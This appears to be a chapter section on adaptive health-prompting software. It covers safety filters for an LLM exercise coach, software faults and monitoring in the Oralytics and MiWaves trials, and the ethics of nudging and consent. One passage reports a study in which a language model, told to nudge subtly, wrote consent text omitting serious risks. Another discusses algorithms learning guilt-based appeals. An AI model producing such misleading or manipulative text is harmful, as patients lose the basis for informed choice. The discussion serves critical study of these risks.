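### Safeguards and what they give up

Using only pre-approved messages rules out invented facts, provided that the programme controls who can change them. But the programme then cannot answer a patient's questions or send messages built around her day, which participants in Hofer and colleagues' trial found more helpful than templates. An approved message can also be wrong for the person who gets it. For example, "Time for a walk" would pass any review but would still have been dangerous for Ruth on that Monday.

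Exclusion rules block certain prompts for certain patients, whatever the learning algorithm estimates. A programme might send no exercise prompts after a hospital stay until a clinician has cleared the patient, and no calorie figures to anyone with a recorded eating disorder. Some patients will miss prompts that would have been safe and useful. The rules also protect only patients whose records are complete. Removing calorie figures for everyone would protect undiagnosed patients too, but it would also withhold them from patients who find them useful.

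Symptom questions can catch problems that aren't in the patient's records. Before suggesting a walk, Ruth's app could ask whether she has new chest pain, breathlessness or dizziness. If she says yes, it would show instructions for getting help instead. Asking at every decision point could mean 12 more questions a week. Asking once each morning would halve that number but miss symptoms that start later in the day. If she doesn't answer, the app shouldn't assume that she is well. Adding a line to the suggestion, such as "skip this and call your doctor if you have chest pain", wouldn't interrupt her again, but she may stop reading it after seeing it many times.

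A programme can check each generated reply before the patient sees it. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) built filters to do this for their exercise coach after interviewing four experts. Separate classifiers check for risks of physical injury, eating disorders, other mental health problems, motivation based on guilt, and inaccurate advice. If any classifier flags a reply, the language model rewrites it. On 100 test examples from outside researchers, with labelling errors corrected, the filters caught about 97% of harmful replies. They also flagged roughly 6 of the 43 safe ones, so some patients would get a more cautious answer than they needed.

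After rewriting, the same classifiers judged only 0.18% of the harmful test replies to be still harmful, but this figure leaves out any harm they can't recognise. No filter can detect a symptom that the patient hasn't mentioned. Jörke and colleagues say that the rewriting reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Simple keyword rules are easier to audit but worse at distinguishing what people mean. In *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, a teenager's mention of "dyed" hair set off a chatbot's crisis procedure. The two other alerts came from someone seeking help for a friend and someone asking about a gift card. Three unnecessary or indirect alerts are acceptable if the rule also catches a real emergency, but the trial had too few alerts to show whether it would. Refusing every question about food or weight would be simpler still, but Wang and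 colleagues argue against this because it would treat ordinary concerns as illness and deny people useful help.

When a patient reports new symptoms, asks to stop a drug or seems to be in crisis, the best response is to hand the conversation to a clinician. This gives up the speed and low cost that made automation attractive, and it works only if a clinician is available. At ACCESS's payment rates, an organisation can't afford to do it often. But if a patient writes about chest pain at two in the morning, the software should direct her to emergency services at once, because help may come too late if her message sits in a clinic's inbox until nine.

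## Software faults and live monitoring

Filters, exclusion rules and handovers to a clinician all depend on software that can fail. A crash is easy to notice, but a system that learns while patients use it keeps running through the more troublesome faults because its algorithm cannot distinguish a wrong value from a real one.

Suppose a toothbrush fails to upload a two-minute session and the software records zero seconds of brushing. In the Oralytics trial, Trella and colleagues used an algorithm that summarised each patient's brushing partly through a weighted average of the last 14 scores, in which the newest counted for 11% and the oldest for 4%. Under that formula, the false zero would affect 14 decisions, lowering the average by 13 seconds at the first and 5 seconds at the last, a week later. It would also slightly distort every patient's prompts until the trial ended, because Oralytics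 updated its algorithm every Sunday using all the data collected so far from all patients. A fault in the data feed could add hundreds of false zeros at once.

Ghosh and colleagues warn that failures can spread "rapidly and silently" because each prompt affects the data that follow. This feedback loop also weakens the usual statistical methods for detecting problems. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) point out that these methods largely assume an algorithm doesn't change its surroundings, whereas a prompting algorithm is meant to change them.

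### Oralytics and MiWaves as software

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how two research teams monitored their systems for such faults. Oralytics ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people at risk of dental disease, each taking part for 70 days. MiWaves ran from March to May 2024 with 122 people aged 18 to 25 who used cannabis at least three times a week, each taking part for 30 days. MiWaves sent prompts suggesting ways to cut down, and its algorithm used engagement with the app as its reward. Both systems had two decision points a day.

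Each system had a phone app, a learning algorithm with its own database, a monitoring system and a "backend controller" program that carried data and decisions between the other parts. Oralytics also relied on a commercial provider's servers for its toothbrush data.

Each morning, the Oralytics algorithm fetched the list of current participants and their latest brushing and app data from the controller, chose their prompts and returned a schedule. The app collected the schedule when the participant next opened it, and the phone's own notification system displayed the prompts. Any of these steps could fail while the others kept running. MiWaves had fewer steps that could fail, because participants reported their cannabis use in the app and the researchers controlled the whole process.

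### What went wrong in Oralytics

Trella and colleagues list these incidents:

| Date | Fault | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Algorithm could not read its database | 1 | Random schedule |
| 16–17 November 2023 | Algorithm went down | 23 | Stored schedule |
| 17 November 2023 | Algorithm could not read its database | 1 | Random schedule |
| 25–30 November 2023 | No app-use data | 1 | Data left out of learning |
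| 15–16 December 2023 | No app-use data | 1 | Data left out of learning |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Algorithm went down | 24 | Stored schedule |
| 21 February 2024 | Algorithm could not read its database | 5 | Random schedule |

The original gives the year as 2024 for five of the November and December days, which must be a misprint because the trial had ended by then. The incidents affected 109 of 5,530 person-days (2%), with each affected person counted once per day. The two crashes account for 94 of the 109.

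Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) explain some of the causes in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*. As more people joined, the algorithm sent more requests for app data than the controller would accept, and the controller began to ignore the excess requests. The second gap in app data came from a badly formatted record. The developers had not found out why the algorithm kept losing its database.

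The table omits two larger problems. Early in the trial, staff noticed on their dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the controller had not waited long enough for all the schedules and had sent some phones blank ones. The developers fixed this on the next business day. Another engineering fault caused seven participants' data to be saved incorrectly, which made all of it unusable. The loss came to 490 person-days, more than four times the total in the table.

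People can also enter values that cause problems later. *SigmaScheduling* (2025), an analysis of the same trial, excluded three more participants because they gave brushing times between midnight and 4 a.m., which corrupted their data. Those times are plausible for someone who works nights, so a check for badly formatted data alone would miss them.

### What went wrong in MiWaves

On the first day, staff removed several people who had joined fraudulently, but the algorithm's list of participants still included them. Because of this mismatch, the software gave one participant the decision it had made for another. The developers fixed this within a day.

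Travel caused a subtler fault. If someone changed time zones and missed a check-in, the controller skipped that decision point and the algorithm received an empty or duplicate record. This happened at fewer than 3% of decision points (at most about 220 of 7,320), so the team left the fault in place and excluded those records from learning. But an empty record also stopped the algorithm from updating that person's time of day, so the time was wrong at later decision points too. This error didn't crash the software, and every message could still have looked normal to the person who received it. The developers corrected the error within two business days.

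The controller and the algorithm also shared a cloud computer, which twice ran so low on memory that both failed. The developers added memory and an alarm, which went off once during the trial. Ghosh and colleagues recommend giving each program its own reserved resources so that one can't make the other fail.

### Red, yellow and green

Both teams graded faults by urgency.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
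|---|---|---|
| Red | Spoils the participant's experience or the scientific value of the data | The algorithm sends someone far too many prompts in a week |
| Yellow | Stops the algorithm from learning or from using its current policy | The algorithm crashes and a stored schedule takes over |
| Green | Leaves a gap in the records that later analysts need | A developer repairs a crash without noting what happened |

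Red faults need immediate repair, yellow ones can wait a little, and green ones only need to be documented. A fallback that protects the participant can turn a red fault into a yellow one. MiWaves checked for red faults automatically and emailed the staff. Oralytics had less time for development, so its staff checked for them by hand.

The grading helps decide which developer to call first, but it can understate the effect on participants. Trella and colleagues discuss the blank schedules under green because the algorithm itself had worked, yet the people affected got no prompts, which fits the definition of red. They graded the mix-up between participants yellow. It probably did little damage with cannabis advice, but in cardiac rehabilitation the same mistake could send a fit patient's walking suggestion to someone whose doctor had told her to rest. A health service would do better to grade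 each fault by the worst harm it could do to a patient.

### Faults that appear only afterwards

Excessive prompting can be detected only from the weekly count, so the patient has already received the messages by the time the count crosses a limit. MiWaves raised an alarm if someone got prompts at more than 80% of the decision points in seven days. With 14 decision points, that takes 12 prompts, so the alarm would come on the sixth day of a full week at the earliest. The Oralytics limit was a prompt at every decision point for seven days, so 13 prompts out of 14 would not have counted as a fault.

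Lower limits catch more faults but produce more false alarms. MiWaves also had an alarm for people who got no prompt at more than 80% of decision points. If the algorithm had had a 50% chance of sending a prompt at every decision point, chance alone would have set off one of these two alarms in 1.3% of person-weeks, or about six times among 122 people in four weeks. Yet Trella and colleagues report that checks on the number of prompts never detected a problem in either trial. The real probabilities may have varied so that the weekly counts evened out, staff may have dismissed chance alarms, or the alarm may not have worked. A team can rule out the last explanation by creating a fake participant who gets 14 prompts in a week. Ghosh and colleagues recommend such stress tests.

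It takes even longer to find out whether the effects an algorithm learned are real. During Oralytics, the algorithm seemed to learn that a morning prompt helped people who had been brushing poorly, had received prompts fairly often and had not opened the app the day before. Trella and colleagues later simulated the trial 500 times with no benefit from prompts in that situation, and the same pattern appeared by chance. The evidence that evening prompts helped poor brushers who had received few prompts did hold up. The algorithm may therefore have sent some morning prompts for no good reason, even though every part of the software worked.

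### Three ways to carry on

The first fallback in Oralytics was a stored schedule. If the phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had. Each morning, the algorithm chose prompts for all the remaining days of a participant's 70. It used current data for the schedule's first day. For the rest of the schedule's first two weeks, it reused the latest brushing average and assumed that the person had not opened the app. After that, it sent each prompt with a probability of one half.

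The stored schedule limited the effects of both crashes, but the app collected new schedules only when someone opened it. A participant who ignored the app for more than two weeks would have had prompts chosen by a coin toss, so the most disengaged people would have got the least personalised treatment.

The second fallback was the coin toss. Oralytics used it for the whole schedule when the algorithm could not build one, and MiWaves used it when the algorithm failed to return a decision.

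The third was to keep the last sound policy when an update failed, which ADAPT will also do. One of the MiWaves memory failures interrupted the daily update. The software had not marked the update as complete, so it returned to the previous policy after restarting and updated successfully the next day. Keeping an old policy is riskier when updates are rare. In LowSalt4Life 2, the salt-reduction trial, a failed update could leave an old policy in place for another two months.

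### Random prompts and frail patients

In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) argue that participants should still get some intervention when the software fails. This is sensible for toothbrushing, because an unneeded prompt does little harm. Using a coin toss to decide whether to send a prompt also keeps the data useful for measuring the prompts' effects.

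A coin toss is a poor default for a frail patient in a walking programme. It is used when the software may have lost her recent data, including any sign of a fall, a hospital stay or a new symptom. With two decision points a day, it would still suggest an average of one walk a day. The same paper notes that when an action can have side effects, as giving a drug can, the patient's current state should restrict which actions are available. If her state is unknown, the safe choice is to send no walking suggestion. She would lose little, because the measured benefits of such prompts are small.

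Sending no message is a worse default for medicines, because a patient who relies on a daily reminder may miss doses without it. A better default is a fixed reminder that names no drug and that the patient and her clinician have agreed on in advance.

A stored schedule can also keep running after someone has decided to stop it. If Ruth went into hospital and the clinic paused her programme while her phone was offline, a schedule like the one in Oralytics could keep suggesting walks for weeks. A schedule that expires after a day or two would limit this. Holding the last policy is safer only if the software still has up-to-date information about her.

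The two trials can't show what is safe for frail people. Oralytics excluded anyone who had health problems that might interfere with data collection or who had an erratic living situation, so its fallbacks ran mostly for people whom a stray prompt was unlikely to harm.

### Reconstructing a decision

Suppose Ruth falls on the walk she took after the nine o'clock prompt. To learn why the software sent the prompt, an investigator needs the data as they were at nine, the version of the policy, the probability of sending and the random number used to decide whether to send. Oralytics stored all of these. Ghosh and colleagues report that both teams also recalculated each update from the stored data and checked that it matched the live update.

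In one deployment of HeartSteps, the walking trial, the algorithm used estimates when step counts arrived late. The software later overwrote those estimates with the true counts without saving them, so nobody can reconstruct how the algorithm made those decisions. In Ruth's case, such a record might show 4,000 steps by nine even though the algorithm had used an estimate of 500, and the investigator would blame the policy for a fault in the data.

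Code changes need the same care. When the MiWaves developers fixed a time-of-day bug during the study, they gave the new code its own version number so that analysts can separate decisions made before the fix from those made after.

### What the monitors miss

All these checks test whether the software did what its designers intended. If Ruth has chest pain and the algorithm suggests a walk, no alarm goes off, because her data have arrived, the probability is within its limits and the weekly count is normal. ADAPT's planned monitoring has the same gap, since everything Liu and colleagues list (data delays, the patient summary, weekly updates, probabilities and fallbacks) concerns the software.

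A design can also stop suiting a patient without any technical fault. Oralytics timed its prompts by the brushing hours people reported, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) states that these hours stayed fixed throughout the trial. Someone whose routine shifted by two hours would have kept getting prompts at the wrong time. Trella and colleagues explicitly limit faults in learning to technical failures, which excludes problems such as a poor starting estimate or a change in the population. In LowSalt4Life 2, Gonzalez and colleagues chose a statistical method that always produces an answer, even from lopsided data, but can't show whether that answer is any good.

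Clinical trials partly fill this gap with ethics committees and, often, independent safety boards. A commercial programme may have neither, so it would need someone outside the product team with the power to stop the prompts. That person would need reports of falls, symptoms, hospital admissions and complaints, matched with the prompts each patient had received. The programme would also need staff on nights and weekends. If a system with 1.1 million users, like Singapore's, had faults at the rate in the Oralytics table, they would affect about 22,000 people on an average day.

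A programme would need to monitor its suppliers too. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the maker of a wearable can change how the device counts steps without telling anyone, and the algorithm might then respond to a drop in walking that never happened.

*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and varied. Keeping a small, randomly chosen group of patients on a simple fixed schedule would address the feedback problem directly. If patients nudged by the learning algorithm began to fall more often or leave the programme sooner than that group, the comparison could reveal harm that no software check would find, provided the harm was not too rare.

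## Autonomy, manipulation and consent

A programme that works correctly and sends only safe advice can still wrong a patient who doesn't want it to influence her. An adult who can understand and weigh a medical decision is generally entitled to refuse treatment, even if her doctors think she is making a mistake. Tuberculosis is a partial exception, because an untreated patient can infect others, and many countries let health authorities isolate someone who refuses treatment. Skipping a statin or a walk endangers nobody else in this way, so the patient should be the one to decide.

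### Forgetting and deciding

Suppose Ruth's electronic bottle shows that she has not taken her statin for two weeks. She may want to take it but forget on busy mornings, or she may have had muscle pain from it, discussed the risks with her doctor and decided to stop. The bottle's data would be the same in both cases. If she is forgetting, the message "Time for your statin" helps her do what she has chosen to do, but if she has decided to stop, it pressures her daily to change her mind.

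Researchers call these unintentional and intentional non-adherence, and surveys may miss the intentional kind. *Validating the Modified Drug Adherence Work-Up (M-DRAW) Tool to Identify and Address* describes a questionnaire given to 26 patients. Nine reported unintentional lapses, and none said they had deliberately stopped. Deliberate refusal may be rare, but people who have stopped a drug on purpose may not want to tell clinic staff and have little reason to join a study about taking medicines.

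Patients can also accept the treatment and refuse the programme. In Switzerland, investigators offered an adherence programme to 275 people with diabetic kidney disease, and 202 declined. *Interprofessional Medication Adherence Program for Patients With Diabetic Kidney Disease* reports that most said they already managed their medicines well and didn't want to disturb their routine. Many used a weekly pill organiser and would have had to replace it with an electronic monitor. *Understanding reasons and factors for participation and non-participation to a medication adherence* reports later interviews with 16 of those who declined. These patients were confident in managing their treatment, and most thought the programme would suit older or more vulnerable people. The investigators could not check whether that confidence was justified.

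When a patient refuses treatment, it is reasonable for a clinician to discuss the decision with her once. She may have misunderstood the risks, or she may be refusing because of a side effect that another drug might not cause. After that conversation, further prompts give her no new information. The software therefore needs a way to record her decision, and the learning algorithm should not be able to override it.

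### The case for nudging

The classic defence of nudges is that influence is often unavoidable. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers better off, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would have chosen on their own. Although the last option sounds the most respectful, customers may have no settled preference for her to follow if the order of the food shapes what they choose.

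Sunstein and Thaler cite research in which people were far more likely to accept a risky procedure when told that 90% of patients were alive after five years than when told that 10% were dead. Doctors showed the same effect. Sunstein and Thaler argue that since someone has to choose the wording, it should be someone who is trying to improve people's lives and leaves them free to opt out.

Sunstein and Thaler reject the assumption that people nearly always choose what is best for themselves. People choose well when they have experience and good information, as with ice cream flavours, and less well when they don't, as with medical treatments. Sunstein and Thaler hope to improve the choices that people would change if they had full information, unlimited ability to think them through and enough willpower.

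That standard justifies prompting Ruth if she forgets to take her statins. If she has decided to stop taking them, it justifies prompting her only if her decision rests on a mistake or a lack of willpower. But a clinician who is sure that statins are worth some muscle pain may assume that every refusal is a mistake, and the standard would then justify prompting everyone.

The claim that influence is unavoidable is also weaker for prompts than for cafeterias. A cafeteria has to put food in some order, but a programme doesn't have to message Ruth at nine. The claim is stronger for the wording of prompts, because any message the programme sends has to present the choice in some way. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* argues more generally that people who deliberately intervene in others' lives take on responsibilities for doing so.

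### Hypernudges and hidden influence

In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that software makes nudges much more powerful. She compares a speed hump with a navigation app. A driver can ignore either, but only the app keeps changing its guidance to suit the car's current position and the traffic. Yeung calls guidance that continually adjusts like this a hypernudge. It draws on the person's own behaviour and on patterns across all users, and the company can reuse the data for other purposes.

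Yeung objects that many nudges work by bypassing a person's reasoning, which makes them a form of deception. Agreeing to a privacy policy doesn't solve this, because permission to use someone's data is not permission to deceive them. Yeung imagines a sign at a cafeteria entrance explaining that the healthier items are displayed more prominently so that customers will choose them. The sign might remove the deception, but Yeung expects it to interfere with the nudge's effect, and quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that such techniques "work best in the dark".

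Yeung's main examples of hypernudges are Google and Facebook. Her claim that hypernudges are extremely powerful does not fit the small effects found in trials of health prompts. A weak influence can still be disrespectful, but it is hard to argue that it has taken control of a patient's life.

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give a more precise account of what makes influence wrong. They describe a car dealership manager who wants staff to work late. The manager can persuade them by pointing out that summer customers shop later, or by offering overtime pay. A credible threat to sack anyone who refuses would be coercion, because it leaves no acceptable alternative. Staff who are persuaded or coerced know how they are being influenced and decide in light of it. Manipulation is influence that is hidden from them, and it typically exploits a weakness in how people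 make decisions.

Influence can be manipulative even when it serves a good cause. In another example from Susser and colleagues, you love martinis but agree that you shouldn't drink tonight, and your friends know that you worry about your weight. Without telling you why, they share articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation even though your friends steered you towards a choice you endorse. A health programme is in much the same position as these friends.

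Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too vague a test, since few people know the psychology behind a graphic warning on a cigarette packet. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can correctly guess why the picture is there and roughly how it works. They consider an influence hidden if it makes people's ordinary assumptions about its purpose and workings wrong. On this account, most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are not manipulative, because they are open and help correct people's weaknesses.

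Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Anne Barnhill regards even blatant guilt trips as manipulative, while Susser and colleagues think that someone who knows she is being made to feel guilty can still decide for herself. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning that the influencer doesn't care whether the other person sees good reasons to act. Many learning algorithms fit this description. If an algorithm is rewarded for the number of pills taken, a message that shames a patient into taking one receives the same reward as a message that helps her understand why taking it matters.

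### What personalisation adds

The algorithm in REINFORCE, the trial of daily texts about diabetes pills, could in principle learn that one patient responds to hearing about her family and another to a warning about loss. Susser and colleagues worry most about this kind of targeting, because exploiting someone's weakness requires knowing what it is. But targeting can also make up for a weakness, as when someone who has trouble planning gets help with planning. An algorithm with data only on the patient's behaviour cannot distinguish helping with a weakness from exploiting it.

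Patients also can't see the alternatives. A cafeteria customer can see the cake behind the fruit, but Ruth sees only the message the software sent her. She doesn't know that another patient got a cheerful suggestion on the morning she got a reminder of what a second heart attack would do to her family. This makes it harder for patients to compare their messages, and for a journalist or patient group to criticise the programme.

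How an algorithm responds when a patient resists depends on which actions it can choose. In HeartSteps, the algorithm could send fewer suggestions to someone who ignored them. REINFORCE sent a text every day, so its algorithm could respond to ignored texts by changing the kind of appeal, but not by sending fewer.

Yeung's comparison with a navigation app, which recalculates the route when the driver ignores it, leaves out the important fact that the driver chose the destination. In most adherence programmes, the designers choose the goal.

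### Three messages

The first message in this table is the plain reminder from the Nudge trial, as quoted in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence to Chronic Cardiovascular*. The other two are invented. All three go to a patient who wants to take her medicine but is late with a refill.

| Message | Can she easily ignore it? | Can she guess why she got it? | Does it exploit a weakness? |
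|---|---|---|---|
| "You are due for a refill on your meds" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Most patients like you refill on time" | Usually | Partly | Possibly, the wish to fit in |
| "Your daughter needs you. Don't miss your pills" | Less easily | Not if an algorithm picked it for her | Yes, guilt and fear |

The plain reminder passes every test. It contains one fact, and she can see its purpose.

The second message follows a principle that the Nudge trial's designers used. Rethinking Clinical Trials explains that messages about social norms can encourage a behaviour by "placing non-adherence outside the definition of typical behavior". Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Minnesota told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes. Although the statement was true, they consider it plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed the information, because the state may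 have hidden its purpose. An adherence programme must also make sure that its claims about other patients are accurate. If the software can choose which patients count as "like you", it can usually find a group that makes the claim true, and a patient has no way to check.

The third message is the hardest to judge. If a nurse who knew the family said it, the patient would understand the appeal and could object. Susser and colleagues would probably not call that manipulation. But suppose an algorithm tried several appeals over a month and settled on mentioning the patient's daughter because that produced the most refills. The patient would reasonably assume that everyone gets this message, or that someone at the clinic wrote it out of concern. Both assumptions would be wrong. The message can therefore be manipulative even though the patient recognises the appeal to guilt, because the way it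 was selected is hidden from her.

Susser and colleagues also require manipulation to succeed. A patient who ignores a message has not been manipulated, even if the message was designed to manipulate her. A health service should judge a message by what it is designed to do, because it can only find out whether the guilt works by sending the message.

Even a plain reminder, which is honest and exploits nothing, becomes a problem if it keeps arriving after a patient has decided to stop the drug, because continuing to send it disregards her decision. The Nudge trial's chatbot did better by asking what made refills difficult, but the choices in the published sample were transport, cost and time. A patient who had decided to stop would have had to write her own reply or send STOP.

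### What defenders of nudging can answer

A programme cannot avoid influencing patients by sticking to the facts, though critics sometimes write as if it could. Even "You are due for a refill" implies that the patient should get one, and the survival figures show that two accurate statements can lead to different choices. A health service that renounced influence would also leave its patients exposed to the influence of food, gambling and tobacco companies. These are good reasons to reject neutrality as an absolute standard, but some presentations are still fairer than others. For example, a clinician can present both sides of the same fact by saying that after five years, 90 patients in 100 are alive and 10 have died.

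Many patients also want the help. People already set alarms, ask relatives to remind them and put their pills next to the kettle, and a programme that reminds them supports their autonomy in the same way. Some like the help to be personal, as respondents to PEARL's exit survey did. Withholding a useful reminder because someone else might find it intrusive would show little respect for the people who asked for it. This argument is convincing for reminders but less so for messages that use guilt, because a patient who asks for reminders has not asked the programme to find out what frightens her.

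There is evidence that nudges can still work when people are told about them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which states what care someone would want if too ill to say. A preselected option influenced their choices, even when the researchers told them about it and let them revise their answers. The experiment used a single form with no real consequences, so it can't show how patients would respond to months of disclosed prompts.

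The VALENTINE trial also offers indirect evidence that messages can work without hiding their purpose. Participants knew that they had joined a study of messages meant to get them moving, and the texts still raised their steps over the next hour. Nobody seems to have tested a fuller disclosure, such as "we mention your daughter because you refill more often when we do". If a message stops working after such a disclosure, its effect probably depended on the patient not knowing why it was chosen.

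The remaining reply is that illness itself limits autonomy. Pain, exhaustion and depression can keep people from doing what they want to do, and a well-timed prompt may restore some control. Yeung discusses critics who reject the traditional view of people as independent, rational choosers. They add that relationships and tools shape everyone's decisions. A patient does not become less autonomous by relying on her husband and a pill organiser.

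This is the strongest argument for helping people who are struggling, but it doesn't justify pressing them harder. Depressed patients may be more easily moved by guilt and more easily harmed by it, and programmes do reach them, as the DIAMANTE trial did. Software also can't determine that a patient's illness has made her refusal invalid. A clinician who has spoken to her has to judge whether she is able to make that particular decision.

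### Staying in by default

How many patients take part depends heavily on whether they have to opt in or opt out. In the Swiss study, where patients had to opt in, 26.5% agreed, whereas in the Nudge trial, where they had to opt out, 90% of those who received the information stayed in. The Swiss programme also required more of its patients, so the default explains only part of the difference.

*Leave me out*, by Sandy, Glorioso and colleagues, cites a closer comparison from a colorectal cancer screening study. Only 2.5% of people opted out when they were enrolled by default, and 23.1% joined when they had to opt in. If the two groups were similar, about three quarters of people would have stayed in if enrolled by default but not signed up themselves. They might have been content to take part, or they might never have read the letter. A programme with 97% participation under default enrolment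 should therefore not treat that figure as a measure of approval.

Sandy and colleagues describe the opt-out process in the Nudge trial. Each patient got a letter with questions and answers about the study, an opt-out form, an optional anonymous survey and a stamped envelope. Patients had four weeks to return the form, and the investigators removed anyone who replied later. Of the 9,046 people whose packets did not come back as undeliverable, 906 opted out. Of those, 451 returned the survey, where they could give more than one reason for opting out.

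| Reason for opting out | Share of survey respondents |
|---|---|
| It would take too much time | 46.6% |
| No need for a reminder | 19.5% |
| Uncomfortable using technology | 18.6% |
| Worried about privacy | 10.9% |
| Worried about a risk to health | 8.4% |
| Don't trust the researchers | 6.9% |
| Not interested | 6.4% |
| Worried about cost | 6.2% |
| Other | 13.7% |

None of the named reasons is an objection to being influenced. Patients may not mind it, or they may not have thought of a refill text as influence. The most common reason was probably a misunderstanding, since taking part meant only receiving a few texts when a refill was late. Sandy and colleagues suggest that a simple description of the time involved could have changed some minds. Consent material can therefore fail by discouraging people from taking part, as well as by persuading them to.

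About 20% of people over 80 opted out, compared with 3% of those aged 50 or under. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients were 32% less likely to opt out than white patients, and Hispanic patients 43% less likely. Sandy and colleagues welcome this because trials often include too few people from these groups.

Another possible explanation is that some patients may not have read the letter, which the investigators could not verify. An opt-out system protects only people who receive the letter, read it and send back a form. At Denver Health, where most patients belong to ethnic or racial minorities, 5.2% of packets were undeliverable, compared with 0.1% at the veterans' health system. The investigators excluded patients whose packets were undeliverable, but the difference suggests that post was a less reliable way of reaching Denver Health's patients. Opting out by text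 would have been easier for some of them, and the trial later allowed patients to do so by texting STOP.

### Consent to an experiment that does not end

A programme whose algorithm keeps learning in routine use may lack the fixed messages, review board and end date that the Nudge trial had. As long as the algorithm sends prompts partly at random, each patient is in a continuing experiment, and when she signs up, nobody knows which messages it will send most often a year later.

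Ethicists have paid little attention to informed consent and transparency in healthcare nudging. In *Ethical Dimensions of Healthcare Nudges*, Shang, Xiong and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of the ethics of these nudges. Autonomy came up in 22 of them, but informed consent and transparency in only four.

Yeung explains why a standard privacy notice is not enough. By one estimate, a person would need 244 hours a year to read every online privacy policy they accept. A full explanation of how a company uses data would overwhelm most readers, and a short one would leave out what they need to know. Companies also may not know how they will use the data later. When Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread between them, it relied on terms of service that users had already accepted. Yeung doubts that Facebook had thought of the experiment when it wrote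 those terms.

One proposed remedy is to renew consent as the system changes. JMIR's *Decoding informed consent* recommends that clinical trials of AI give participants accessible updates if the model evolves, and keep consent forms under 15,000 characters and, for high-risk trials, at or below a tenth-grade reading level. But ADAPT will update its policy every week. If Ruth had to approve each update, the requests would burden her and she would soon approve them without reading them.

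It makes more sense for a patient to agree to limits on what the algorithm may do. She could consent to an algorithm that chooses between walking suggestions, at most twice a day, using her step count and app use. The programme would have to ask again before using a new kind of data, appealing to her family, pursuing a different goal or sharing what it had learned with an insurer. Within those limits, the algorithm could keep learning without further permission. A patient who doesn't want the algorithm to learn from her should still be able to get a fixed reminder. Otherwise, she would have to consent to the experiment to get ordinary help.

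The request for consent can itself be a nudge, particularly if a language model writes it. TU Braunschweig's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?* (2026) summarises a case study based on an early cancer drug trial. Researchers had ChatGPT-5 write the consent text three times, with standard instructions, with instructions to be strictly neutral and with instructions to nudge people subtly towards joining. The nudged version stressed close monitoring, the reversibility of side effects and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks that the other two versions disclosed, including bleeding and a heart rhythm disturbance.

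TU Braunschweig says this shows how much can change "without changing a single fact". Leaving out a risk of bleeding is worse than that suggests, because a patient who doesn't know about the risk can't give informed consent. The study was exploratory and covered one trial and one model. It shows that a model can write a misleading text when told to steer people, not that it will do so unprompted. The researchers therefore want ethics committees to see the model's instructions as well as its output, and want a ban on instructions that favour recruitment.

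The same risk would arise if an adherence programme used a chatbot to enrol patients and judged it by how many joined. Reviewers may not be equipped to assess this risk. *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* (2023), a paper on the ethics of using behaviour-change techniques to recruit trial participants, concedes that neither researchers nor ethics committees are well equipped to make the necessary assessments.

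### Goals that patients set

Since a navigation app's user chooses the destination, an obvious improvement is to let patients do the same. Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change*, point out that earlier algorithms maximise an outcome chosen by researchers, such as steps, as if everyone wanted as many as possible. They modified Thompson sampling so that each person has her own reward:

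reward = w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂ + …

Each U scores how well one goal or preference is met, and each w is the weight given to it. The weights add up to 1. The algorithm still uses everyone's data to learn how prompts affect steps, but it chooses each person's prompts using that person's own reward. People can change their goals at any time without restarting the algorithm.

In an invented example, Ruth wants to walk 6,000 steps a day and would rather not get prompts at weekends. Her step goal has a weight of 0.7 and scores steps ÷ 6,000, capped at 1. Her wish for quiet has a weight of 0.3 and scores 1 on a weekend day without a prompt and 0 on a weekend day with one. The software expects her to walk 3,000 steps on Saturday without a prompt.

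| Action on Saturday | Expected steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 3,000 | 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 |
| Prompt with a moderate effect | 4,500 | 0.53 + 0 = 0.53 |
| Prompt with a large effect | 6,000 | 0.70 + 0 = 0.70 |

An algorithm that maximised steps would send either prompt. With Ruth's own reward, it would withhold the prompt with a moderate effect and would never prompt her for steps beyond 6,000. But it would still send a prompt with a large enough effect, even though she had asked for quiet, because the reward only weighs her preference against the prompt's effect. If a patient rules out weekend messages or any mention of her family, the programme should remove those options before the algorithm chooses.

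In simulations of walking and gym attendance, the modified algorithm did better than one that ignored personal goals and one that learned from each user separately. Mandyam and colleagues have not shown that real patients would set useful goals or find the programme more respectful. Some goals would also be unsafe, such as a very low calorie target from someone with an eating disorder, so a clinician may need to set limits. The method allows designers to choose how much weight the patient's preferences get, and they can set it so low that her choices have little effect.

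### Reasons, exits and skills

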